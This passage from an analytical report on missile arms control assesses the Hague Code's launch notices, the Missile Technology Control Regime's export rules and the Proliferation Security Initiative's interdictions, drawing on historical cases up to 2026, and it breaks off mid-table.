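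The only exact public percentages come from the Youth Group, which gives an "implementation rate" of 66.9 percent in 2017 and 73.1 percent in 2018. It attributes the figures to Germany and applies them to launch notices, but neither figure appears in the source it cites, a press release that the HCoC Subscribing States (2019) adopted at their annual meeting. The percentages look more like rates for annual declarations, which every subscriber is supposed to file. If so, about 93 of the nearly 140 subscribers filed in 2017 and about 102 in 2018. If the figures do refer to launch notices, subscribers failed to announce more than a quarter of their launches in 2018.

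Even an accurate rate for all subscribers would show little about those with missiles. If all 125 states without launches filed their declarations and the other 20 sent nothing, the rate would be 86 percent, well above either published figure. Maitre and Meyzonnade call the record of those 20 "perfectly satisfactory", but they give no numbers, and their institute, the Foundation for Strategic Research in Paris, runs the EU-funded project that supports the Code. Brockmann and Héau, who work on missile controls at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, note that the rates for declarations and notices are not public.

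The early record was poor. In 2009 Dennis Gormley, a missile specialist at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, wrote that the United States and Russia had both failed to carry out their reporting duties. The two countries had the world's largest missile arsenals and tested often. Since 2002 the United States had said it would base its notices and declarations on a notification system it was planning with Russia, as part of a joint centre for sharing launch data. The plan for the centre had stalled, which also held up American reporting under the Code.

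For almost seven years, the two states with the most to report ignored a promise that would have taken very little effort to keep. This was a failure to comply, but it doesn't look like cheating. The two governments were already telling each other about their long-range tests under an older agreement, so they had the information ready and little to hide. Their neglect fits Chayes and Chayes's view that most breaches are not deliberate cheating. It also shows that the other subscribers could put little pressure on them.

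In July 2009 Presidents Obama and Medvedev agreed to revive the plan for the joint centre, and the G8 leaders said they were confident that all subscribers would soon fully meet their commitments. Practice did improve, and by 2022, according to Maitre and Meyzonnade, subscribers generally gave notice of long-range missile tests and space launches. The Code's support project also reports, in nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), that the United States and Russia now send notices under the Code as well as to each other.

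After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, delegates walked out of that year's annual meeting, which ended early because subscribers could not agree on whether their public statement should mention the invasion. In 2023 one government blocked even a summary by the chair. Brockmann reports in *Arms control, non-proliferation and use of missiles* that observers believed it was Russia. But Russia remained a subscriber and kept attending the meetings, and subscribers kept exchanging notices. In May 2026 subscribers again agreed on a press release, at a meeting for which 74 delegations, about half the membership, had registered.

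The notices continued after the diplomacy broke down, which is probably the best evidence in the Code's favour. Neither Russia nor the Western states want their tests mistaken for attacks, and the war gave them more reason to avoid this. Still, outsiders largely have to trust that the notices have continued. Russia tested its Sarmat intercontinental missile on 12 May 2026, according to the Foundation for Strategic Research (2026), but researchers could not check on the Code's website whether it had given notice beforehand.

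Members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange similar reports. The convention is a binding treaty, but the reporting is a political commitment. Members agreed in 1986 to report each year on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they added biological defence programmes and past weapons programmes. For about three decades, fewer than half of the members reported in a typical year. The Hague Code's reporting rate is higher, but its reports take less work because most countries have no missiles to describe, while nearly all have laboratories or outbreaks.

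The biological returns are more open, because the UN publishes a list of the states that file them and many governments make theirs public. But states have not always filed honestly. The Soviet Union filed returns in the late 1980s while secretly running a vast programme to make biological weapons, which Russia partly admitted in 1992. Similarly, a high rate of declarations under the Hague Code would not show that the declarations were true.

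### What a launch notice is for

In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian sounding rocket for an American missile fired from a submarine towards Moscow. President Yeltsin's aides readied the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear strike, before the Russians concluded that the rocket was no threat. Norway had given notice of the launch, but according to Maitre, the Russian foreign ministry had failed to pass it on.

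Satellites and radar can spot a launch almost at once and track the rocket until it lands. They are much worse at showing whether it is a test, a civilian flight or the start of an attack, and there is little time to find out, because a missile can cross thousands of kilometres within half an hour. If a state gives advance notice of the launch site, the time window and the direction of flight, an officer can match the trace on the screen to the notice.

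The Code would have solved only part of the problem that led to the 1995 alarm. Its website sends launch notices to every subscribing government, but each government must still pass them to its radar operators, and that step failed in Moscow. Maitre recommends sending notices directly to offices staffed around the clock. Subscribers also report some launches inconsistently, including those of sounding rockets, the type that caused the 1995 alarm.

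In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce missile tests that would fly beyond their own territory towards the other side. In May 1988 they signed a binding agreement covering every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. It requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice, with the planned date, launch area and impact area, through centres that the two governments had set up to reduce nuclear risks. The agreement is still in operation. India and Pakistan later made their own bilateral agreement, as did China and Russia.

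| Agreement | Signed or adopted | Who receives notice | Launches covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1988 | The other party | Intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles |
| Hague Code | 2002 | All 145 subscribers | Ballistic missiles and space rockets, without agreed definitions |
| India and Pakistan | 2005 | The other party | Ballistic missile tests, within limits on flight path and impact zone |
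| China and Russia | 2009 | The other party | Ballistic missiles and space rockets, within limits on range and direction |

Washington and Moscow built up a long record of notifying each other under the binding 1988 agreement while they neglected the Code. Comparing the two arrangements can't show what the binding form contributed, because they differ in many other ways. The 1988 agreement is between two countries that could destroy each other within an hour, and both have satellites that would immediately reveal an unannounced launch. In the repeated game described earlier, neither could hide a breach for even one round. Most of the Code's subscribers have no such means of checking.

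The bilateral agreements also show that China and Pakistan do not object in principle to announcing launches. Each tells one neighbour about some of its tests but declines to tell 145 governments. The Code adds a wider audience, including countries under the flight path that have no satellites and no bilateral agreement with the testing state.

### The dispute over China's test in 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a long-range ballistic missile over the Pacific. The missile came down about 300 kilometres east of Tonga, according to Taiwanese sources cited by nonproliferation.eu. China had warned several governments and announced temporary restrictions on shipping and aircraft. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed that they had received notice, though they objected to the test. The United States complained that China had left out some of the countries concerned and given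 the others two hours' notice at most, according to China Military's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026).

On 11 August the United States and forty other states responded with a joint statement at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. In the text, which Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, they did not name China but described "recent missile testing activity in the Pacific area" as dangerous and out of line with the practice of most states. They called on all countries that launch long-range missiles or space rockets to give at least 24 hours' notice, including the class of missile, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. They mentioned the Hague Code, to which all 41 subscribed, as one way of doing so. Russia and India, which also subscribe and have large missile programmes, did not sign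 the statement.

China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, replied the same day that his country had given notice as a gesture of goodwill, and called the criticism "typical political manipulation and blatant double standards". He added that nobody should question China's "legitimate and reasonable defense modernization", according to Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026). In nonproliferation.eu's summary, Li argued that neither the Code nor China's earlier notices placed it under any obligation, and criticised American notification practice. The next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the signatories of hypocrisy.

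China has a good case on compliance, because it never subscribed to the Code and so broke no promise under it. The signatories were also asking for more than subscribers promise one another, since the Code sets no deadline and the 24-hour minimum comes from elsewhere, most obviously the 1988 agreement. But the signatories have the better argument about danger. If the American account is right, two hours is very little time for a foreign ministry to alert radar crews, airlines and ships, and in 1995 a message sent well ahead still failed to arrive. China could easily have given a few more hours' warning, since it had to clear the sea and airspace anyway.

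The dispute also set back a more promising idea, a direct exchange of launch notices between the United States and China. According to Brockmann, the United States was reportedly considering such a proposal in late 2023, after President Biden met President Xi. Like China's existing arrangement with Russia, the agreement would involve a single partner and rules that both sides helped to write, but it would not help Tonga.

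### Has the Code restrained any missile programme?

In the August statement the signatories assured China that regular notification does not "constrain any nation's military development or operational needs". This is a sensible argument for giving notice, and it also fairly describes the Code's reporting rules. A state can announce every test of a new missile and still deploy as many as it wants. Only the Code's general pledge of restraint could prevent this, and that pledge is too vague for anyone to say when a state has broken it.

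Subscribers have continued to build missiles. Besides Russia's test of the Sarmat, which Moscow says has a range of more than 15,000 kilometres, the Foundation for Strategic Research lists an Indian test of a hypersonic anti-ship missile in April 2026. Neither test breached the Code. Nothing in the public record suggests that either country would have built more missiles without it. Fewer states have ballistic missiles than in 2002, though many of those that gave them up were retiring old Soviet models.

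Maitre and Meyzonnade's review of the Code's first twenty years names no missile programme that a subscriber cancelled, delayed or cut because of it, though they had every reason to advertise such a success. They concede that the Code's contribution to curbing the spread of missiles is hard to evaluate, and Brockmann and Héau reach much the same conclusion. An official may have won an argument in a closed meeting by citing the Code, but until such a case comes to light, there is no good reason to credit the Code with restraining anybody.

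The case that the Code improved transparency is stronger. Before 2002 no worldwide system for launch notices existed, and the United States and Russia announced their long-range tests mainly to each other. They now also notify 143 other governments. They took years to start, but without the Code they would have had no common channel for these notices and probably little inclination to build one. VCDNP reports that speakers at the Vienna workshop in February 2026 said subscribers receive more specific and detailed information than they could find in open sources. The gain is modest, because states usually issue public warnings to pilots and ships about their tests anyway. Notices under the Code add the class of missile and the direction of flight.

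The Youth Group proposes that subscribers publish the annual declarations, after a delay if necessary, so that researchers could compare them with the launches they track themselves. That would finally show whether the 20 or so states with launches report them accurately. But access to the closed website is one of the main attractions of subscribing, especially for countries without their own intelligence services, and a government that could read the declarations without subscribing would have less reason to join.

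## Have voluntary export rules slowed the spread of missiles?

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has probably slowed the spread of ballistic missiles, most clearly in countries that needed foreign parts and wanted good relations with Washington. It is harder to say how much its members' promises contributed, because American sanctions and the end of the Cold War also helped slow it. The regime requires more of its members than the Hague Code does, because a company loses a sale when its export licence is refused.

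### How the regime works

The members' shared list of controlled goods is strictest on rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Richard Speier's history of the negotiations, quoted in Tom Karako's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* for the Washington think tank CSIS, traces these figures to a Pentagon working group in June 1983. A specialist at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory had estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. The group based the distance on Korea, the smallest region where it expected such missiles to appear.

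Rockets and drones above this threshold belong to Category I, as do their main parts, such as rocket stages and guidance systems. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, governments apply a "strong presumption to deny" such exports, whatever the buyer wants them for. They may make exceptions on "rare occasions" if the buyer's government gives binding assurances about how it will use the goods. The guidelines completely ban only the export of factories for making Category I items, because a factory creates a new supplier.

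Category II covers missiles and drones that can fly 300 kilometres with a lighter payload, and many materials, instruments and machines that also have civilian uses. Governments decide on exports of these items case by case. The full list, the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), runs to 82 pages.

The list includes space rockets as well as missiles. According to Bowen's *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (1997), the United States needed about 18 months to persuade its six partners to accept this. Several of them had space industries with customers abroad.

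If one member refuses to license a sale of gyroscopes to a foreign rocket programme, the buyer could try a company in another member state, whose government might see no harm in the deal. To prevent this, members report their refusals to one another and promise not to approve a sale that another member has turned down. This "no undercut" rule works only if the reports arrive in time. *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, published by the Arms Control Association, reports that a US government audit in 2002 found 65 percent of members were not reporting refusals promptly, and that slow reporting continued afterwards.

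The regime has no inspectors, and its guidelines leave each export to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government. A member can therefore approve a sale that every other member thinks unwise and still claim to have followed the rules.

### What American sanctions added

The founding members enforced their rules poorly at first. In the winter of 1987–88 it emerged that West European companies, some of them from member states, were supplying Argentina's Condor II missile project. In January 1989 a Pentagon official said he had spent two years trying and failing to get the Commerce Department to control machines for mixing rocket propellant.

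In November 1990 Congress passed a law requiring the US government to sanction any company, American or foreign, that took part in trade the regime prohibited. President George H. W. Bush's administration had opposed the law because it wanted to weigh missile sales against other interests, but then used it to extract promises from suppliers outside the regime. Israel agreed to follow the guidelines after the United States threatened to sanction Israeli arms companies for helping South Africa build a rocket. The United States imposed two years of sanctions on the South African state arms company that received the help.

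Under the law, the president could not impose sanctions on a sale that another member's government had authorised, unless fraud was involved. A French company with a French licence was therefore safe from sanctions, but a Chinese company making the same sale with Beijing's approval was not. This gave non-members a reason to join, or at least to promise Washington that they would follow the guidelines.

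Sanctions worked only on those that stood to lose American business. Israel depended on American defence business, but North Korea had almost no trade with the United States. The United States also applied sanctions selectively, waiving them on Russia and Brazil over a transfer of rocket technology because it wanted Russia in the regime. A paper written for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States described the United States as generally reluctant to punish sales of civilian goods that could be used in missiles.

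The regime is a political commitment, but the United States backed it with binding national law. This makes it hard to separate the influence of the guidelines from fear of American penalties, especially among countries outside the regime.

### Condor II and the programmes Brazil and South Africa gave up

Condor II was meant to have a range of 800 to 1,000 kilometres. Argentina called it a satellite launcher, but in July 1988 American intelligence concluded that the plan was to supply Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each. That September the regime's members made the project a priority at their first policy meeting, in Rome. The United States also pressed West Germany and Italy to tighten their export controls. Companies in Sweden and Switzerland, which were then outside the regime, had helped Argentina, and both countries later joined.

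Argentina announced the end of the project in 1990. Bowen attributes this largely to the members' embargo and to American diplomatic pressure. Argentina also had other reasons to stop, since it was in a severe economic crisis and its new president, Carlos Menem, wanted closer ties with the United States. But the project relied on European technology, which the embargo made harder to get just when Argentina could least afford to replace it. The regime deserves substantial credit, even though its members had helped to create the problem.

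The embargo nearly halted Brazil's work on a satellite launcher and kept the country from completing two families of military missiles. Brazil gave up the missiles, passed an export control law and joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1995. In return, it kept the launcher and could buy parts for it from other members. Critics in Washington complained that the regime was becoming a "missile supermarket", because the parts would work equally well in a weapon. Brazil has not built a long-range ballistic missile since, so the bargain seems to have worked.

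South Africa abandoned its space rocket two years before it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1995. Its government said that it wanted to remove suspicion about its intentions and gain access to sensitive technology, and that the rocket could not compete with launchers already on the market. The Bush administration had pressed the same commercial argument on South Africa. The country was also ending apartheid and had just dismantled its nuclear weapons, which removed the main military use for a large rocket. The regime's part in the decision is therefore less certain than in Brazil's.

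Experts disagree about why these countries stopped. Karp, in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, adds Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and Ukraine to the countries that gave up long-range missile programmes. He argues that technical difficulty cannot explain their decisions, because several of them went on developing space rockets. In his view, they accepted a norm against spreading missiles. Bowen puts more weight on the embargo. The Brazilian case supports him, since Brazil's civilian rocket stalled too.

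South Korea is a poor example of a lasting norm because it restrained its missile programme only as long as the United States insisted. In 1979 it agreed with the United States to keep its missiles to a range of 180 kilometres. The two governments raised the limit to 300 and then 800 kilometres before abolishing it in 2021, according to CSIS, and South Korea now has a large missile force aimed at the North.

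Individual licence decisions are better evidence of the regime's effect than cancelled programmes, because fewer other causes could explain them. Around 1990, France wanted to sell rocket engine technology to the Indian and Brazilian space programmes. It argued that the regime should not block peaceful projects, but gave up the sales after the United States objected. In 2006, India sought cruise missiles and missile technology from the European company MBDA. The Indian press reported that the deal collapsed in last-minute talks, but Gormley thinks it more likely that the French government blocked it because of the regime's rules. If he is right, France gave up a large sale to a friendly country because of the regime, which suggests that the promise constrained members to some extent.

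### North Korean, Chinese and Russian sales

North Korea sold Scud missiles, and the technology to make them, to Iran and Syria in the early 1990s. It later supplied Iran and Pakistan with the longer-range Nodong. American sanctions had no visible effect, because missile sales were one of North Korea's few sources of foreign currency. Braun and Chyba call this trade "second-tier proliferation", in which former customers become suppliers. They see it as a strong challenge to any policy that relies on controlling supply.

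North Korea's missile exports fell sharply after the early 1990s. The analyst Joshua Pollack, whose work Karp summarises, found that export controls mattered but falling demand mattered more. Members of the export control regime may have contributed to the fall in demand by talking buyers out of purchases, but nobody has shown how often that happened.

China was a harder case, because it wanted both missile sales and American trade. Its sale to Saudi Arabia of missiles with a range of 2,700 kilometres came to light in 1988. China had also developed a smaller missile for export, the M-11, with an advertised range of 280 kilometres, just short of the regime's threshold. The United States argued that with a lighter warhead the M-11 could fly more than 300 kilometres and still carry over 500 kilograms. The dispute mattered because China was transferring M-11 technology to Pakistan.

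| Year | What China promised or did |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Promised in writing to observe the regime's guidelines, partly in return for the lifting of US sanctions |
| 1992–93 | Supplied M-11 missiles to Pakistan |
| 1994 | Promised not to export missiles above the threshold, and accepted that their potential range counts, in return for the lifting of further sanctions |
| 1996 | Was helping Pakistan build an M-11 factory, according to American reports |
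| 2000 | Promised not to help any country develop missiles that could carry nuclear weapons |
| 2002 | Published its own list of missile goods that need an export licence |
| 2004 | Failed to gain membership of the regime after a US veto |

China mostly stopped selling complete missiles after the M-11 transfer. In 2012, Karp judged that neither China nor Russia still appeared to be selling large ballistic missiles. The timing suggests that sanctions and promises together changed what China sold. But Chinese companies kept supplying parts and know-how, and American diplomatic cables alleged that Chinese-made rocket parts were still reaching Iran in 2010. The factory in Pakistan was arguably worse than selling missiles, because it would let Pakistan make its own.

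Bowen thinks the gap between what China said and what it did was partly due to its fragmented political and military system, which let arms exporters act with little fear of punishment. If so, some of the transfers were failures of control rather than deliberate cheating. This fits Chayes and Chayes's explanation of why states break rules, but the transfers were a concern for India whatever their cause.

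Chinese officials also objected that the regime was unfair. In 1995 a vice foreign minister pointed out that fighter aircraft can also deliver nuclear weapons, and called it a "double standard" to restrict missiles but not fighters. The United States, by far the largest arms exporter, sold aircraft. When the regime began, American officials had said that it left out aircraft because missiles strike faster and because nobody could realistically control such a large, old market. The second reason is practical, but it does not address the charge of unfairness.

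Russia's record shows that joining the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) does not guarantee compliance. In 1993 Russia agreed to sell India rocket engines without the technology to manufacture them, but 60 to 80 percent of that technology reportedly went to India anyway. After Russia became a member in 1995, missile guidance parts from Russia were found in Jordan on their way to Iraq, and plans and production technology for a 2,000-kilometre missile reached Iran. Moscow denied involvement. Either it had broken its promise or it could not enforce its own export laws. Today Russia buys missiles and drones from Iran and North Korea, two of the countries that MTCR members most wanted to keep from getting them. The MTCR guidelines govern exports and do not address a member's own purchases.

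### How much of the decline can the regime claim?

Thirty-four states had ballistic missiles in 2002 and at least 27 in 2022, according to Brockmann and Héau. The regime may have contributed to any decline by leaving states that were retiring old Soviet missiles few places to buy replacements, but some of those states had probably lost interest in the weapons when the Cold War ended.

The count is also a poor measure of what the regime achieved. It starts in 2002, more than a decade after Condor II ended, and it leaves out countries that abandoned a missile before deploying it. A lower number of owners also does not mean less danger. The number of missile types in service rose considerably over the same twenty years, as a few states with large programmes built new ones. Brockmann and Héau themselves warn against using the count as a measure of success.

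Karp estimates that roughly a dozen countries were considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s, compared with four candidates in 2012: Iran, North Korea, India and possibly Pakistan. He gives the Missile Technology Control Regime part of the credit for the drop, and the decline of wars between states another large part.

In 1995, American intelligence agencies predicted that no country beyond the established nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach the mainland United States within 15 years, partly because the regime made the technology hard to buy. A panel under Robert Gates, a former director of the Central Intelligence Agency, objected that the forecast put "too much of a burden" on a voluntary arrangement. The forecast proved right, since North Korea did not test an intercontinental missile until 2017. But long-range rockets are hard to build even without an embargo,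 and North Korea was very poor, so the forecast may have come true for other reasons.

The spread of cruise missiles is evidence against the regime's effectiveness. Members are supposed to apply the same threshold to these missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, yet the number of states that own them rose from 3 in 2002 to at least 25 in 2022. Much of their technology is also used in ordinary aircraft, so it is easier to obtain. Leading members also made cruise missiles respectable by using them in war from 1991 onwards. According to Gormley, the United States allowed South Korea to develop cruise missiles with a range of 500 kilometres as long as they carried less than 500 kilograms. South Korea then began work on four types with ranges of up to 1,500 kilometres. The regime seems to have worked best where members controlled a scarce technology and did not much want to sell it.

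Statistical evidence is thin. Barkley (2008), in *Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, studied 119 countries from 1967 to 1997. A country became more likely to acquire ballistic missiles as more of its neighbours had them. Norms arising from the regime lowered that probability, but not enough to offset the effect of neighbours' missiles. Even this modest estimate is uncertain, because the regime existed for only the last ten years of the data and the Cold War ended in the same period. The result does fit the cases of Brazil, which had no neighbour with ballistic missiles to fear, and Pakistan, which had India.

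Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* finds that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting one. These successes are easy to miss because a state that is deterred never has sanctions imposed on it, so the visible cases are mostly failures. The same may be true of missile controls, in which case the well-known examples of states that persisted with missile programmes would understate what the controls achieve.

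Others are more sceptical. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), R. Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined 21 programmes to build centrifuges, which enrich uranium. He called it "misguided" to believe that most countries need imported equipment to develop nuclear weapons. In *Beyond the MTCR*, Mistry argues that the regime may temporarily weaken a state's determination to build missiles but cannot prevent it from eventually doing so.

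A delay can still be useful, because it gives neighbours time to adjust and gives a government time to change its mind or lose power. Argentina and South Africa both had new leaders by the time they gave up their rockets, but India and Israel kept theirs.

### Home production and members' exceptions

India and Israel started their missile programmes early and imported Western technology before the Missile Technology Control Regime cut it off, so they could make much of what they could no longer buy. Bowen nevertheless thinks India's programme would have been much further along by 1997 without the embargo. India later joined the regime and kept its missiles. The missile specialist Uzi Rubin argues that Iran's programme has likewise reached a point where export controls can't stop it, although imported parts may still speed its progress.

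Another weakness is that the members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule or a new member. The United States blocked China's application in 2004 because it feared that even a reformed China would weaken the standards. This kept out one of the most important suppliers and left the members unable to hold China to the "no undercut" rule.

Consensus has not stopped suppliers from making exceptions for favoured countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a similar voluntary arrangement for nuclear exports, began in the 1970s in response to India's first nuclear test. One of its main rules bars nuclear sales to countries, other than the recognised nuclear powers, that do not open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection. In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group exempted India, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Supporters hoped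 to draw India into the system of controls, but the exemption showed that a country could build nuclear weapons, wait, and regain access to the market.

A member that cannot change a rule can also reinterpret it. The United States has done this repeatedly since 2020, mainly to sell drones. The largest American drones exceed the 500-kilogram and 300-kilometre threshold, so the presumption of denial applied to them as it did to ballistic missiles. The United States first tried to change the regime's rules on such drones. Ford (2020), then a senior State Department official, described this effort in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*. The United States then invoked its "national discretion" and announced that it would treat some drones flying slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. It invited the other members to do the same, according to Janes.

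In January 2025 the Biden administration went beyond drones with a policy that allowed more exports of Category I missiles, drones and space rockets to "certain partners" with strong export controls, apparently including countries outside the regime. In September 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would review drone exports in much the same way as exports of fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites Reuters reporting that this could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones. China had made a similar comparison with fighter aircraft thirty years earlier to argue that the regime was unfair.

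The changes in 2026 were narrower. A US rule of 13 August let exporters ship many commercial drones that fly for less than three hours to most destinations without a licence, raising the limit from 30 minutes. The rule kept missile technology controls on drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres, according to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026). The State Department still calls the regime an important part of American security policy.

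Karako wants the United States to go further and presume approval for exports to close allies. He argues in the CSIS brief that American refusals to sell drones helped Turkey, Israel, South Korea and China build their own industries. Buyers still got drones, often on looser conditions. This argument is strong for drones, which many countries can now make, but weaker for long-range ballistic missiles, which far fewer can.

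Van Diepen, a former American official who worked on these controls, warns in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* that other suppliers will claim the same discretion. He is especially worried about space rockets. The United States has long opposed the Iranian and North Korean space programmes because it regards a space rocket as in effect a ballistic missile. Its new policy allows help for some space programmes outside the regime, but not for military missiles. Russia could draw the same distinction to justify assisting Iran, and the United States would find it harder to object.

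## Has the Proliferation Security Initiative stopped dangerous cargo?

The Proliferation Security Initiative has probably helped to stop some shipments bound for nuclear and missile programmes, but too much of its record is secret to tell how many, or which would have got through without it. Its founders wanted to close a gap in export controls, which work only if the seller's government applies them. North Korea's government does not, so other states can stop its missile exports only while they are on a ship or plane within reach.

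### The freighter that Washington let go

In December 2002 American intelligence was tracking the *So San*, a freighter from North Korea that it believed was carrying Scud missiles. A Spanish warship intercepted it in the Arabian Sea on 9 December, and when the captain refused to stop, Spanish forces boarded by helicopter. They and American naval personnel found, under bags of cement, 15 Scuds, 15 conventional warheads and 23 containers of nitric acid for fuelling the missiles. This account comes from National Institute Press' *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2009), a study by former American officials who helped set up the initiative.

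The boarding was lawful because the ship flew no flag and North Korea's registry listed no ship of that name, which made it stateless. But nothing in international law allowed Spain or the United States to keep the cargo. Yemen, whose embassy in Washington had denied buying Scuds, now insisted that the missiles were its own. Two days after the boarding, the United States let the ship sail on to Yemen.

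American officials studied what had gone wrong, and on 31 May 2003 President Bush proposed the initiative in a speech in Krakow. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) points out that it is unclear whether the initiative would have changed the outcome. It created no new power to seize cargo, and the Scuds would still have been a legal purchase by a government that the United States had decided not to antagonize.

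### What participants promise

In September 2003 the 11 founding states adopted the Statement of Interdiction Principles. A country joins by endorsing them, and 116 had done so by December 2025, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025). Members promise to take "effective measures" against shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related goods, to share information quickly and to strengthen their own laws. They also promise to search suspect ships under their own flag, inspect suspect cargo in their ports and keep suspect planes out of their airspace. If another state asks to board one of their ships, they promise only to "seriously consider" agreeing. These promises apply only as far as national and international law already allow.

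A state that considers such a request and turns it down has therefore kept its promise, so compliance is almost meaningless as a test. The list of 116 endorsers is weak evidence of what any of them would do if asked to stop a ship. The American guidance for new participants is no firmer, encouraging them to "indicate willingness" to help and to name equipment that "might contribute".

American officials like to call the initiative "an activity, not an organization", and it has no secretariat or budget of its own. Officials from 21 of the participating states meet as the Operational Experts Group, which plans joint exercises, and each government pays for its own part. For 2017, the US Congress let the Pentagon spend $4 million on the initiative.

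### From tip to seizure

An interdiction usually begins with intelligence about a shipment, often from the United States. The government that holds the intelligence either acts on it or passes it to a state better placed to act. The cargo's location determines which state that is. Before the cargo leaves, the exporter's government can refuse a licence. Once it is in a port, customs officers can search the ship and seize anything that violates local law. Officials look for any usable legal ground, even a minor violation unrelated to their main suspicion.

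Cargo is hardest to stop on the high seas. Normally, only the state whose flag a ship flies has authority over it there, and other states need that state's consent to board. Stateless ships are an exception, which is why Spain could board the *So San*. Consent to board does not necessarily include the right to take the cargo. Ships on non-commercial government service are immune, and military aircraft pose the same problem. In the summer of 2002, a Pakistani military plane reportedly collected missiles in North Korea, and according to the Congressional Research Service, participants could not have intercepted it under the initiative.

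Merchant ships often fly the flag of a country with low taxes and loose rules, and their owners can switch registries quickly. Between 2004 and 2010 the United States signed boarding agreements with 11 flag states, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, the three largest registries by tonnage. The flag state typically has two hours to refuse a request to board, and under some agreements its silence counts as consent. These agreements are legally binding, so the most specific promises connected with the initiative are not political commitments.

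It is unclear how often anyone has used the agreements. In 2006 an American official would not tell reporters whether they had led to any seizure of weapons cargo, according to Arms Control Today's *Interdiction Initiative Results Obscure*. In a publicly known case from 2011, Belize gave the United States permission to board the *Light*, a ship under its flag, according to CSIS's *Counterproliferation Strategy & the Proliferation Security Initiative*.

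A state can also stop a shipment by closing its airspace to the plane carrying it. In June 2007 the United States suspected that a Syrian plane due to fly to North Korea and back would carry missile-related cargo. It shared its suspicions with another government, which refused to let the plane through, and the flight never took place.

A state that receives a tip about a cargo has to decide whether to believe it. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but a search in Saudi Arabia found none. Even when the intelligence is accurate, the state may not know whether to stop the cargo, because most of the goods in question also have civilian uses. It has to guess what the buyer intends, and it may interfere with legitimate trade.

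### The dispute over the *BBC China*

The interdiction that American officials cited most often took place in October 2003, a few weeks after the founders adopted the Principles. The *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, was carrying parts for uranium centrifuges from Dubai to Libya. The parts came from a factory in Malaysia that worked for A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who ran a black market in nuclear technology. The United States and Britain approached Germany and Italy. After passing through the Suez Canal, the ship changed course for the Italian port of Taranto, where officials found and confiscated the parts.

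Two months later Libya agreed to give up its nuclear weapons programme. Condoleezza Rice, then the US national security adviser, said the initiative had "already proven its worth". But John Wolf, the State Department's senior nonproliferation official at the time, later told a reporter that the operation was "separate" from the initiative and came out of earlier work on Khan's network. *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* (Boese, 2005) reports that a foreign official familiar with the operation agreed with Wolf. Within days Rice, by then secretary of state, described the initiative more cautiously as the "framework for action" behind the seizure.

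The National Institute study defends the original claim with testimony from an unnamed German official, who said the German government did not deliberate over the request, because it had just committed itself to exactly this kind of action. Such direct evidence that a promise influenced a decision is rare, and there is none for the Hague Code's pledge of restraint. The testimony is weaker evidence because the people who collected it had helped create the initiative. Germany had also stopped such shipments before 2003, and two close allies were asking it to keep nuclear equipment from Libya. The Principles may have sped up the decision by some days, but the intelligence work that found the shipment began before they existed.

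### Counting interdictions

In May 2005 Rice announced that the United States and ten partners had cooperated on 11 "successful efforts" in nine months. In June 2006 Robert Joseph, an under secretary of state and one of the initiative's architects, reported roughly two dozen cases in the year to April. The following month he said the initiative had helped stop more than 30 shipments. In 2009 a former official gave the National Institute study a total of about 50.

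These figures are hard to reconcile. If participants had stopped just over 30 shipments by mid-2006 and 50 by early 2009, they stopped fewer than 20 in almost three years, which is less than Joseph had reported for a single year. Either interdictions had become much rarer or the officials were counting different things. The former official counted only operations that the participants had consciously connected with the initiative. Another official told a briefing in 2008 that a success was when "you stop anything from going to a proliferation destination". That definition would also include routine seizures by a participant's customs service, even if they had no connection with the initiative.

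In Arms Control Wonk's *PSI* (2005), the missile specialist Jeffrey Lewis tried to identify Rice's 11 cases from press reports and officials' remarks. He found nine, some of them guesses. One was a police seizure of centrifuge parts in South Africa, which was not a participant in the initiative. Lewis also found a failure that Rice had not mentioned. An Iranian company with reported links to the missile programme bought a mobile crane from a German firm. The crane left Hamburg in April 2005 and reached Iran, even though the United States had held consultations about it under the initiative.

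The fullest disclosure came in May 2008, when the United States described five cases to a conference of participants in Washington.

| Date | Cargo | How it was stopped |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Coolers for Iran's heavy-water reactor programme | A European government refused an export licence |
| November 2006 | Steel plates for Iran, possibly for missile parts | A country on the route sent them back to the supplier's country |
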